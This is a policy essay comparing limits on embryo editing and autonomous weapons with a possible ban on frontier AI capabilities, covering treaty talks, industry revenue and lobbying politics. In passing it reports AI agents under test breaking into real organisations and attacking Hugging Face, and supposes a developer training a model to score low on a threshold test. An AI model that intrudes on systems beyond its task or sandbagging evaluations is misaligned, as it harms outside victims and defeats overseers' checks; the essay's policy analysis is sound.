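In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. He had tried to alter the CCR5 gene to make them resistant to HIV, which their father carried. A third child was born later. Chinese guidelines from 2003 ruled out such pregnancies, but breaking them was not a crime in itself. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen convicted him of practising medicine illegally and sentenced him to three years in prison.

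After this public breach, some prominent scientists, including Eric Lander and Emmanuelle Charpentier, called in *Nature* for a moratorium on edited babies but supported continued editing in the laboratory, according to *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*. Chinese legislators drew the same distinction. Since March 2021, it has been a crime in China to implant an edited or cloned human embryo, with up to seven years in prison in the worst cases. Scientists may still edit embryos for research if an ethics committee approves.

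Japan's guidelines had no penalties either, and in July 2026 its parliament passed a similar law, which bans transferring edited embryos, eggs or sperm into a womb. The penalties take effect in July 2027, and basic research remains legal under ministerial supervision, according to UA.News' *Japan to introduce penalties for reproductive genome editing*. The government's bill set a maximum of ten years in prison, a fine of 10 million yen (about $63,000), or both. It also required researchers to register their plans and wait 60 days before editing an embryo, as Diario Libre's *Japón busca prohibir los "bebés de diseño"* (2026) reported.

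California responded to an ineffective ban on assault weapons by banning more guns. China and Japan instead responded to weak rules on embryo editing by adding penalties for the uses they already restricted, and still allowed laboratory research. If people keep making fake nudes despite the EU's ban, legislators may do as China and Japan did and choose heavier penalties for the apps over limits on the image models.

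Japan's waiting period and register are the only sign of restrictions moving from the application toward the research. Officials would learn from them who has the capability, which a government would need to know before it could ban the capability itself. For now, the law uses them to keep research separate from reproduction.

### Companies preparing for the ban to end

The three children in He's experiment are the only confirmed births of edited children, and nobody has proved that they cloned a person. Meanwhile, the techniques have improved greatly. Scientists in Oregon obtained stem cells from cloned human embryos in 2013, and a laboratory in Shanghai cloned monkeys in 2018. Newer editing tools make fewer mistakes than the version of CRISPR that He used.

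This is a good record for a limit on an application, but few people have wanted to break these limits. Cloning and editing were so risky for mother and child that even people who saw nothing wrong with them in principle mostly opposed trying them, and few parents wanted a clone. The limits may have held as much for these reasons as because of the law.

That is starting to change for editing. The Californian company Preventive has raised about $30 million from investors including Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, according to Origo's *Jön az à la carte-bébik kora* (2026). Cathy Tie's first company in the field, Manhattan Genomics, closed in March 2026 after its founders fell out, and she then started Origin Genomics. Origin Genomics said in its launch announcement that it was "solely focused on research". But Tie hopes its data will persuade Congress to lift the American ban, according to NPR's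 *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026). The ban is a clause in spending laws that stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials with edited embryos. Congress has included it since 2015 and has to keep renewing it, so opponents can try to remove it without repealing a permanent law.

The research that the bans left open is giving some people a reason to fight the bans. NPR describes a New York couple who want to have children without passing on a mutation that causes bowel cancer, and who donated three embryos to Origin Genomics and invested in the company. Volokh expected that a legal marijuana industry forbidden to advertise would likewise have a reason to fight the advertising ban. A ban on releasing a dangerous AI model would face the same problem on a much larger scale, because the developer would already have spent a huge sum on building it.

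Other biotechnology companies are on the opposite side. In May 2025, three organisations that represent gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year worldwide moratorium on heritable editing. One of them, the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, has more than 400 members. The three organisations have a commercial reason as well as an ethical one, because a scandal over edited babies could damage confidence in treatments for living patients. They repeated the call in November 2025, citing commercial efforts to normalise heritable editing, according to ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Re-affirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025).

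*Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, 2025) proposes stronger laws, denying funding and academic rewards to researchers who pursue unsanctioned work, and restricting access to the necessary equipment and materials. These restrictions would apply at an earlier stage than a ban on pregnancies. They are the best sign in the field that defending a limit on an application can lead people to seek control over the means. But this is still a proposal, and the restrictions would apply to people who plan to make babies, so ordinary embryo research could continue.

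A ban in one country may also push the practice into another. The bioethicist R. Alta Charo told NPR that she fears "genome-editing tourism", in which parents travel to clinics where rules are looser. Lucas Harrington, who later co-founded Preventive, estimated in 2024 that editing an embryo could cost as little as a few thousand dollars. If the technique becomes safe at that price, determined customers will put pressure on the limits for the first time.

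### Whether releasing a model is like implanting an embryo

So far, banning an application has rarely led governments to ban the research behind it. Campaigners could accept this and still argue that it does little harm to their cause, because they may not need a capability ban for every danger if limiting the application can keep people safe for decades while the capability grows.

Unlike an edited embryo in a freezer, an AI model can act while its developer is still training or testing it. In 2026, models under test broke into real computer systems, although nobody had released them for that purpose. A limit that applied only from release would come too late to prevent such accidents, as would any rule with a research exclusion as broad as the EU AI Act's.

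For deliberate misuse, though, releasing a model is a fairly good equivalent of implanting an embryo. A stranger can't ask a model for help with a pathogen until the developer gives the public access or someone steals the model. Campaigners already seem to draw this distinction. Two of the example rules in the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* limit applications. The rule on weapons of mass destruction would prohibit deploying systems that help people build them, and the rule on hacking would prohibit "uncontrolled release". The rules on self-replication and on systems that nobody can shut down would also prohibit development, which makes them capability bans, and they address dangers that could arise inside the laboratory.

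Even a rule on release would be harder to write than a rule on implantation, because a developer may use a model internally for months, then open it to testers, then to a few customers, and only later to everyone. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have restricted most internal use as well as release. Legislators worried about accidents could go further and forbid developers to connect a model to outside networks until it had passed certain tests in isolation. That would still allow the research but delay testing on real systems.

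AI developers also have more to gain than embryo researchers from the work that such bans leave legal. A company can use a model it may not release to write software or help design the next model, whereas an edited embryo that nobody may implant has little commercial value beyond what scientists learn from it. A company might therefore obey a ban on release for years while becoming more capable.

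Finally, a single violation could do much more harm with AI than with embryo editing. He Jiankui broke the rule in secret, and the authorities acted only after the twins were born. His experiment affected three children and any descendants they may have, and the rule survived. If a developer published a model that could help people make biological weapons, anyone could copy it within hours, and imprisoning the developer would not remove the copies. A ban on releasing such a model would have to prevent even the first violation, so regulators would need to inspect developers before release, using much the same tests and access to laboratories that a capability ban requires.

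## Autonomous weapons as a test of whether AI bans reach the military

Several of the world's strongest armed forces want autonomous weapons, whereas hardly anyone wanted gene-edited babies when governments banned them. *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (News, 2026) describes these weapons as able to select and attack a target without anyone approving the strike. Governments have discussed limits on such weapons in Geneva since 2014. These talks are the closest current test of whether a ban on dangerous AI can pass while great powers compete over the technology.

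The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants governments to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that armies design or use to target people directly, according to The Times of Israel's *UN to debate rules for 'killer robots'*. The ban on unpredictable weapons would be close to a capability ban, because they would be illegal whatever their target. The rule on targeting people would be partly a use ban, since an army could break it with a weapon it may lawfully fire at a tank.

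### Twelve years of talks

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 members that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. Its 1996 landmine rules were so weak that campaigners sought a treaty elsewhere. Members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. Hypothetically, if each member independently had a 99 percent chance of accepting a text, the chance that all 128 would accept it would be only about 28 percent.

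Diplomats met informally until 2016, and a formal group of governmental experts took over in 2017. In 2019 the convention's members endorsed 11 guiding principles. These state that international humanitarian law, the law on conduct in war, applies fully to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them. They also state that any measures should not hamper progress in peaceful uses of autonomous technology. None of the principles prohibits a weapon, and the one on peaceful uses discourages limits on AI development.

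In 2023 the members told the experts to formulate "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", so governments could work on the contents without deciding whether they would be binding. The Dutch chair then revised a two-tier "rolling text" from one session to the next. Under it, states would prohibit weapons that no commander could use lawfully, for example because nobody can limit their effects, and regulate the rest through measures such as limits on targets, duration and area. In September 2025, 42 states called the text a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 did, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

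Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the experts agreed in September 2026 on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons. A shared definition is progress, and nobody has yet managed one for superintelligence. But agreeing on it took more than a decade, and campaigners thought the rest of the text had lost most of its force.

### The conference of November 2026

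The experts' mandate ran until the convention's Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November 2026. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. A Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant committee suggested 30 days and a 2028 deadline (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The United States proposed a five-year process leading to a non-binding instrument.

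Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) describes how the mandate shrank over the week. At first, a clear majority backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, every operative part of the proposal was in square brackets. On Friday the term "framework protocol" appeared, which few delegates seemed to understand. The majority then gave up the word "protocol", and by two on Saturday morning the text had been reduced to an offer to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". The article's publisher campaigns for a treaty, but the Swiss conference president confirmed the dispute over wording in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

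Russia reportedly still objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". The delegates then replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate" and deleted the reference to prohibitions. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that the experts now have two years to develop an instrument and may recommend making it a binding protocol. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. A treaty does remain possible, but any member can veto it again in 2028.

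CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) attributes the weak result to opposition from the United States, Russia and Israel. All three argue that existing humanitarian law is enough or nearly enough, and the United States and Russia would accept voluntary guidelines at most. India has called a binding treaty premature.

China's position is the most interesting one to compare with frontier AI. In 2018 it said it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but made clear that the ban should not cover developing them. It has since defined the "unacceptable" kind so narrowly that a weapon qualifies only if, among other things, nobody can switch it off once it has started, and few armies would want such a weapon. One French researcher describes China's stance as "carefully cultivated ambiguity". China thus separates use from capability, as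 critics of the precedent argument do, and treats its own weapons programmes as permitted.

### What 163 votes can achieve

The UN General Assembly has passed a resolution on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. The Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and includes every member state, votes in the autumn, and the full Assembly usually votes again in December.

| Year | First Committee: for, against, abstaining | Full Assembly: for, against, abstaining |
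|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164, 5, 8 | 152, 4, 11 |
| 2024 | 161, 3, 13 | 166, 3, 15 |
| 2025 | 156, 5, 8 | 164, 6, 7 |
| 2026 | 163, 5, 9 | Due in December |

Support has hardly changed, at about 160 governments, but the majority has asked for more each time. In 2023 it asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, according to CADE's *UN General Assembly adopts resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*. In 2025 it asked the Geneva experts to complete the elements of an instrument with a view to future negotiations, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. In 2026 it called for a move to negotiations.

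Most of the key military powers have moved toward opposition or kept their positions. The United States voted for the resolutions of 2023 and 2024. By late 2025 it had joined Russia in opposing UN resolutions on military AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. In October 2026 it voted no alongside Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea. Russia has voted no every year. Israel abstained in 2023 and 2024 and later voted no. China abstained in 2023, 2024 and 2026. India voted no in 2023, abstained in 2024 and was not among the five opponents in 2026.

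About 84 percent of the UN's members supported the latest resolution, far above Finnemore and Sikkink's rough tipping point for a norm cascade. No cascade has followed, because most of the states whose weapons a treaty would restrict did not support the resolution. The resolutions are not binding, but they keep the subject on the agenda and make it easier for the majority to leave the Geneva talks and write a treaty without the opponents, as governments did with landmines.

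Such a treaty would put pressure on companies that export drones and on the countries that buy them. It would not stop Russia, which has reportedly killed people with fully autonomous drones in Ukraine. Fear of facing a neighbour outside the treaty already affects votes. Ukraine, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland all abstained in 2024 (Human Rights Watch, 2024), and the last four have since left the landmine treaty. A majority without the main producers could do somewhat more about frontier models, because 160 governments could together shut a developer out of much of the world market, though they could not stop it from training the model at home.

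### Why landmines were easier

In *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (2021), political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer compared the campaign against autonomous weapons with the earlier campaigns against landmines and blinding lasers. They concluded that campaigners had copied a strategy from those successes that did not suit autonomous weapons. The differences between the three cases help explain why the talks in Geneva stalled, and each can be checked to see whether it also applies to frontier AI.

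Unlike a landmine, which is a physical object, autonomy is a function that engineers can add to a drone, a ship or a missile battery, sometimes through a software update. An inspector might not be able to tell which of two identical drones needs a human to approve its strikes. Rosert and Sauer therefore favour a duty to keep humans in control rather than a ban on a category of weapon.

Dangerous capabilities in frontier models are at least as hard to define and isolate as autonomous weapons, because the model that could help design a pathogen may also write a company's invoices. But frontier AI is probably easier to monitor, because inspectors could count the chips used to train a model, whereas an autonomous drone may need only a cheap processor.

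Campaigners against landmines could also show the public people who had lost their legs. The victim of an autonomous drone looks the same as the victim of a piloted one, and outsiders often cannot establish whether a human chose the target. Frontier models have so far produced even fewer victims of the kind campaigners warn about. A disaster could quickly change that, but a ban adopted only after an engineered pandemic would have failed at its main purpose. The campaign against blinding lasers offers some hope. It also had almost no victims to show, and it succeeded partly because everyone can imagine going blind.

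The most serious obstacle to banning autonomous weapons is their military value. Earlier treaties banned landmines, which militaries could replace at some cost, and blinding lasers, which they had little need for. Autonomy could speed up reactions, put fewer soldiers at risk and keep drones working when the enemy jams their radio link. Frontier models could also bring military advantages, along with commercial ones that no weapon offers, so on this point a capability ban should be harder to pass than the stalled treaty on autonomous weapons.

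A technology's expected value makes a state reluctant to give it up only if the state expects to control it. A commander has little use for a weapon that may attack his own troops, which is presumably why even China can call a weapon without an off switch unacceptable. If governments came to believe that superintelligence would escape its owners' control, they might give it up for the same reason. Rival powers would be much less willing to give up a model that reliably helps its owner break into foreign networks, because it has no such drawback.

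### Blinding lasers and nuclear launch

Governments, including those of great powers, have nevertheless banned a new weapon before armies used it, under the same convention and consensus rule. In October 1995 the convention's members agreed on a protocol that bars states from using lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness or transferring them to anyone. The United States and China, which had both developed such weapons, joined the protocol, as did Russia.

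The protocol is a poor basis for a capability ban, though, because it lets states make and keep the weapons and does not prohibit blindness as a side effect of other military lasers, such as range-finders. More than 31 years later, its members have not extended it to production.

The talks on autonomous weapons also allow an unusually direct test of whether an earlier ban makes a later one easier. They take place under the same treaty as the successful ban on blinding lasers, with procedures already in place and many of the same governments taking part. Campaigners have cited the laser ban throughout. Yet the convention's last new protocol, on unexploded munitions, dates from 2003. The laser ban may have encouraged governments to take up autonomous weapons in this forum, but it has not been enough to produce a second preemptive ban.

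At a meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They did not sign a treaty, define human control or provide for checks. An AI system could still interpret radar warnings and recommend a launch under their statement, as long as a person made the decision. The United States had already adopted human control over nuclear use as its own policy in 2022.

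The following year the General Assembly addressed the subject for the first time, in a resolution calling on nuclear-armed states to ensure that humans keep ultimate control over these weapons. The United States and Russia opposed it, according to the Arms Control Association. They may have objected to other parts of the text. Even so, the United States opposed a general call for a principle it had already stated jointly with one rival, which suggests that agreement between two powers does not easily widen into a general rule.

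### Whether the talks draw on civilian AI bans

No delegation appears to have cited the EU's prohibited practices, the UNESCO text on social scoring or a city's facial recognition ban as a reason to prohibit autonomous weapons. Delegates in Geneva argue about humanitarian law, such as whether a machine can distinguish a soldier from a civilian. In November they argued over whether a new instrument should do more than "clarify" or "codify" that law. The EU AI Act would also be an awkward precedent for European diplomats because it exempts military systems.

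Campaigners have tried to connect the two subjects. Stop Killer Robots, the main coalition against these weapons, uses the term "digital dehumanisation" for machines that reduce people to data and act on it, in policing or in war. This is an attempt at the grafting Finnemore and Sikkink describe. The reason for the old norm fits the new one fairly well, because facial recognition and autonomous targeting both let software sort people.

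The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, campaigns on both autonomous weapons and superintelligence. But its founders were worried about advanced AI before they took up weapons, so their work on weapons did not lead them to that concern. A 2026 survey by the institute found that 94 percent of British respondents supported a treaty to control AI weapons. The institute has an interest in that result, but earlier polls also found broad opposition to fully autonomous weapons, so the treaty has not stalled for lack of public support.

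### Anthropic's limits on military use

A company can try to set limits by contract that governments will not agree to in a treaty. In early 2026 the US Department of War demanded that Anthropic let it use the company's Claude models for any lawful purpose. On 26 February Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained in a statement why the company would keep its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

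Amodei argued that mass surveillance of Americans was incompatible with democratic values, but he objected to fully autonomous weapons because, he wrote, current models were not reliable enough to operate without human oversight. He accepted that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence. His limit on weapons therefore depends on the current state of the technology, and like the facial recognition bans that were justified by error rates, it will be harder to defend as the technology improves.

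President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label usually meant for suppliers linked to foreign adversaries. Anthropic challenged the designation in court. OpenAI quickly reached an agreement with the department. OpenAI said its terms also excluded mass domestic surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force, but it accepted the principle that the military could use the models for all lawful purposes.

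That principle shows how much a company's limits on military use depend on public law. American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but neither it nor any treaty forbids autonomous weapons. If the Geneva talks had produced a binding ban and the United States had joined it, the department's own demand for "lawful" use would have excluded the weapons, and Anthropic would not have needed its clause. Without such a ban, a supplier's refusal binds only that supplier, and a government can turn to a competitor. The administration was also prepared to punish a leading American developer over two narrow limits on use, so it would probably fight much harder against a law that stopped that developer from building the models at all.

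## Who would pay for a capability ban, and how that differs from a use ban

The Trump administration punished Anthropic over two clauses in a contract. A law that stopped the company from building its next model would cost it far more, and would also hurt its suppliers and shareholders. James Q. Wilson, an American political scientist, argued that the fight over a policy depends on who bears its costs and who gets its benefits, and especially on whether each group is small or large.

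### Wilson's four kinds of politics

Wilson outlined the scheme in the 1970s and developed it in a 1980 book on regulation, according to Contemporary Thinkers' *The Politics of Regulation*. *A Framework for Considering Where and How Policy Is Determined* names the scheme's four boxes.

Client politics arises when a policy benefits a small group at a slight cost to everybody else, as a subsidy for one product does. The group lobbies quietly and few people object. Interest-group politics arises when the costs and benefits both fall on small groups, such as employers and unions, which then fight each other over the policy. When both are spread widely, the politics is majoritarian, and Gustavsson (1980), in *Types of Policy and Types of Politics*, expects little conflict except over ideology. In entrepreneurial politics, a small group bears the costs and the public benefits, so somebody has to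 rouse people who each have little to gain against opponents who each have a lot to lose.

| Ban | Who pays | Who benefits | Kind of politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social scoring | Public agencies and some companies, slightly | Anyone who might be scored | Majoritarian |
| Nudification | App makers and careless chatbot providers | Anyone whose photograph is online | Entrepreneurial, against weak opponents |
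| Frontier capability | A few developers, their suppliers and investors | Almost everyone, if the danger is real | Entrepreneurial, against strong opponents |

The nudification ban is therefore a closer political precedent for a capability ban than the social-scoring ban is. A capability ban would face much stronger opponents than the nudification ban did, but strong opponents sometimes lose. Wilson's example was American car-safety law, which Congress passed in the 1960s over the objections of well-organised companies.

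Gustavsson pointed out that the scheme depends on the baseline. If a government lowers its top tax rate from 65 to 60 percent, people see a favour to the rich, although the rich still pay more than they would without an income tax. Similarly, a capability ban would look like a burden on a few companies today, but once it was in force, a company asking for an exemption could seem to want a special favour. This change in baseline would help keep a ban in place, but it does not help pass one.

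### The money at stake

*Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue (recent revenue extrapolated to a full year) had reached $81 billion by November 2026. Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026), citing a Wall Street Journal report, puts OpenAI's at roughly $50 billion at the end of both September and November. *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) had put it at nearly $70 billion in September, apparently because that figure included the gross revenue of OpenAI's partners. The two companies' totals are not directly comparable because, according to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), Anthropic counts sales made through cloud companies as its own revenue, while OpenAI counts only its share of some of them.

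The banned uses are almost certainly worth very little by comparison. Even if all the world's nudification apps together earned $1 billion a year, which is a generous assumption, that would be less than Anthropic takes in over five days at its November rate.

The developers have also committed to spending hundreds of billions of dollars. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) puts Anthropic's computing commitments at nearly $900 billion. An earlier New York Times tally, cited in The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026), came to at most $807 billion over the coming decade, some of it conditional. Freedom Bunker puts OpenAI's commitments at about $750 billion through the end of the decade.

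Anthropic cannot cancel most of its cloud contracts, about $450 billion worth, according to a report quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports that one set of agreements, with SpaceX's AI business, will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available. If a ban left that capacity idle for six months, Anthropic would owe about $18.6 billion for computing it didn't use. The actual loss would be smaller, because the company could use some of the chips to run its existing models for customers.

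Under a capability ban, developers could keep selling models that lack the forbidden ability, so many current sales would continue. The ban would mainly threaten revenue growth. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion and an operating loss of $10.9 billion (The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, 2026). The company has told investors to expect revenue of about $105 billion in 2027, three times this year's. If investors stopped believing that forecast, they might stop covering the losses. A start-up founder interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) said the leading companies have to "raise another $20 billion every year" and need revenue growth to do it.

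The suppliers Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, TSMC, Google and Microsoft all bought Anthropic shares in a private placement worth $26 billion, so a ban would hurt both their sales and their investments. Ordinary savers have also been able to buy shares since Anthropic's stock market debut on 19 November, at a valuation of about $2 trillion. Amodei and six co-founders still hold about 10 percent, worth nearly $150 billion, but some of the cost of a ban would now fall on people who have never worked in AI, which could make the ban less popular.

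Companies have lobbied harder when they had more to lose. Amazon spent $12,000 on lobbying when Portland stopped shops and hotels from using face recognition. California's proposed ban on releasing dangerous models drew major lobbying campaigns and was then vetoed. People who would be safer under such a ban find it harder to organise than companies do, because each of them would be just as safe if others did the campaigning.

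Voters may make up for some of this. The Korea Times says AI "arguably" helped Democrats sceptical of data centres win the midterm elections. People living next to a planned data centre have a personal reason to want AI to grow more slowly, so a capability ban could attract motivated supporters that the social-scoring ban never had. But many of these residents might be satisfied if the company built the data centre elsewhere.

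### Rivalry with China

Many American politicians fear that a pause on frontier AI, unlike a ban on social scoring, would let rival countries get ahead. At the UN in September, President Trump said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and claimed that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot", Roll Call reported.

The two halves of Trump's argument are in tension, because if the American lead is large, the country could stop for a while and still be ahead. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's estimate that an American pause would gain only about six months is a better argument against the United States stopping alone, even though the institute wants a global halt.

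Some politicians want an agreement with China because they worry about it. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called in September for a deal on "basic inspections and safety standards".

It is unclear how much China's developers want the capabilities that worry campaigners most. A professor from China told Field and colleagues in 2025 that Chinese AI companies were "very application oriented" and that people there thought an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build ever better AI systems, was years away. If he was right, China had little reason either to race toward one or to sign a treaty against it. One professor's impression is weak evidence for either conclusion, particularly after a year of rapid progress.

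### Victims and forecasts

Wilson observed that campaigns in entrepreneurial politics usually attack an "evil", personified if possible in a company, an industry or a victim. The campaign against nudification could point to a company, X, and to victims such as Sweden's deputy prime minister. Campaigners for a capability ban have well-known companies to attack but few victims to point to, because most of the harm they warn about has not happened yet. When Senator Sanders presented his superintelligence bill, he had to compare the danger to other kinds of disaster, such as Chernobyl and a global pandemic.

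*Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that a coalition of advocacy groups is suing Anthropic and other developers for knowingly building models capable of catastrophic harm. If a court accepted this argument, developers would have to pay for a capability that no legislature had banned. But courts usually expect claimants to show that somebody has harmed them, and showing that a model could cause harm doesn't prove that it has.

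Relying on outrage also affects how legislators write a law. Wilson thought legislators in such campaigns had little reason to compromise, because doing so would weaken the moral appeal that won them support. Refusing to compromise does little damage when the banned material is easy to recognise, as a fake nude is. But a capability ban needs thresholds, exemptions for researchers and a testing method, and legislators can settle these only by bargaining over details that provoke no outrage.

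### Defining the forbidden thing

Field and colleagues invited 182 AI researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed. Twenty of them considered AI that automates AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks. But they were divided over setting a red line there, even though in the study a red line meant only a limit that should trigger "a big response", not necessarily a ban.

A forecasting researcher at a non-profit described the central difficulty: "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger behind it. If a law banned any model that scored above 80 percent on a test of research tasks, a developer could train its model to do badly on the test, or divide the work among several models that each stayed below the limit. The law could also ban a harmless model that scored 85 percent. The gap between the rule and the danger is much smaller for nudification,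 because the image an inspector gets from the app is the harm itself.

Other researchers worried about timing. One formerly at a frontier company said that drawing a line too early could hold back useful work and drawing it too late would be useless. A scientist still at such a company expected that some capabilities people now fear would turn out to be "not that big of a deal". Timing was less of a problem for legislators with social scoring, since they could already see what they were banning.

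A former employee of a frontier company called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". A crude limit will sometimes block a model it shouldn't, but a company will find it harder to argue its way past that limit than to persuade an official to accept its safeguards.

According to the study's abstract, almost all the researchers favoured transparency measures, such as reports on how far AI research had been automated. But only five clearly preferred transparency to fixed thresholds, so the interviews do not show that researchers reject bans. The sample was small and not random, and an AI model, Claude, helped classify the researchers' positions.

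Use bans are also hard to define. The EU's ban on social scoring depends on whether people are treated badly in an "unrelated" context, which no inspector can measure. But a regulator can decide such cases one at a time and correct mistakes later, while a mistake about a frontier model could be permanent.

### Where a capability ban has the advantage

Frontier developers are easier to find than the makers of small apps. Field and colleagues count five American companies at the frontier: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) points out that their training runs are visible for now because they need so many chips. Anybody can build a nudification app on someone else's model, and most of the popular nudification apps in the EU were still online on the day the ban took effect.

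Having few targets to inspect matters most when a single breach could be disastrous. Suppose inspectors have a 99 percent chance of catching a breach at each developer, independently of the others. If all five developers cheated, the inspectors would catch every one of them about 95 percent of the time (0.99⁵). If a thousand app makers cheated, inspectors would need a 99.995 percent chance of catching each one to catch them all as often. A regulator could plausibly put permanent staff in five companies, but not in a thousand.

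Anthropic's stock market listing makes inspection even easier, because the company had to publish what it had agreed to pay for computing and to whom. No government would reveal this about a secret weapons programme. Inspectors could check Anthropic's contracts against the suppliers' records.

But this advantage could shrink while legislators debate. Seventeen of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve AI with advanced research skills for internal use, where outsiders would see less of it.

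Catastrophic risk also threatens the people who make the decisions. Social scoring and police face recognition do the most harm to people who often have little influence, such as welfare claimants and residents of heavily policed areas. An engineered pandemic could also kill ministers, generals and the owners of AI companies. Barnett and Scher consider it highly likely that AI development on its present course will end in catastrophe, including human extinction. Even someone who held a much milder version of this view would have a selfish reason to support a ban.

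Powerful people may not support a ban even if they fear for their own safety, because they also expect to gain the most from AI and may think they can keep it under control. Barnett and Scher therefore propose starting with an "off switch", the technical, legal and institutional means for governments to halt frontier AI together if they decide to. They argue that even people who doubt that AI will escape human control should want this, because it would also help against terrorism and other threats to national security. An off switch would cost developers much less than a ban, at least until governments used it. It would also provide much of what a later ban would need, which no use ban could do.

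Developers might prefer a limit that binds their rivals too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two companies each expect a value of 5 if both keep racing, after allowing for the danger. If both slow down, each expects 6. If only one slows down, it gets 0 and its rival gets 8. Each company does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 5. A law that slowed both would raise each company's value to 6. A ban on nudification has no similar benefit for the companies it targets, because a company that sells only fake nudes loses its business whether or not its competitors lose theirs.

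Customers switch between developers quickly, which suggests that a developer that slowed down alone would lose business. OpenAI's share of business spending, measured against Anthropic's, rose from about 20 percent in January to nearly 60 percent after it released GPT-6 in September, then fell to the mid-30s by early December after a disappointing successor, according to Freedom Bunker.

### What moved the companies in 2026

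Wilson's scheme would make a capability ban look very unlikely if every company in the industry opposed limits, but in 2026 the industry was divided. In July, nearly 700 OpenAI agents joined in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of hacking skills, AFP reported in *Nearly 700 AI agents coordinated Hugging Face attack says report* (2026). At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). OpenAI paused some of its training in August and more in September after another incident. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic also delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns.

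On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to slow down in an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He thought "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time to make their models safer. ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) that OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

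These endorsements are much weaker than support for a ban. On thezvi's reading, Anthropic's stock market filing commits the company to admitting outside evaluators, but not to slowing down unless the rest of the industry does. In the same filing, Anthropic describes AI that improves AI as the core of its business plan and warns that it will lose to its rivals without such AI. A red line on self-improving AI would thus forbid what the company has told investors it must achieve. OpenAI had launched GPT-6.2 by the end of November.

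On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which cannot be enforced in court. Trump also vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press. The accord forbids no capability, and companies gave up little by signing it. Still, it suggests that the largest developers will accept outside scrutiny more readily than limits on what they may build, much as they did with California's and New York's frontier laws.

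The timing of these events is some evidence that incidents prompt restraint more than use bans do. Anthropic loosened its promise to pause a year after the EU's bans began to apply in February 2025, whereas OpenAI's pauses followed within weeks of serious incidents. Anthropic warned investors in a filing of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and gave the recent cybersecurity incidents as an example of what can go wrong with autonomous AI, according to Hindustan Times. The sponsors of the Sanders–Casar bill also cited incidents and no banned uses. If a passage in Amodei's essay or the accord cited existing use bans, it would support the campaigners' case, but the incidents would still better explain when the companies acted.

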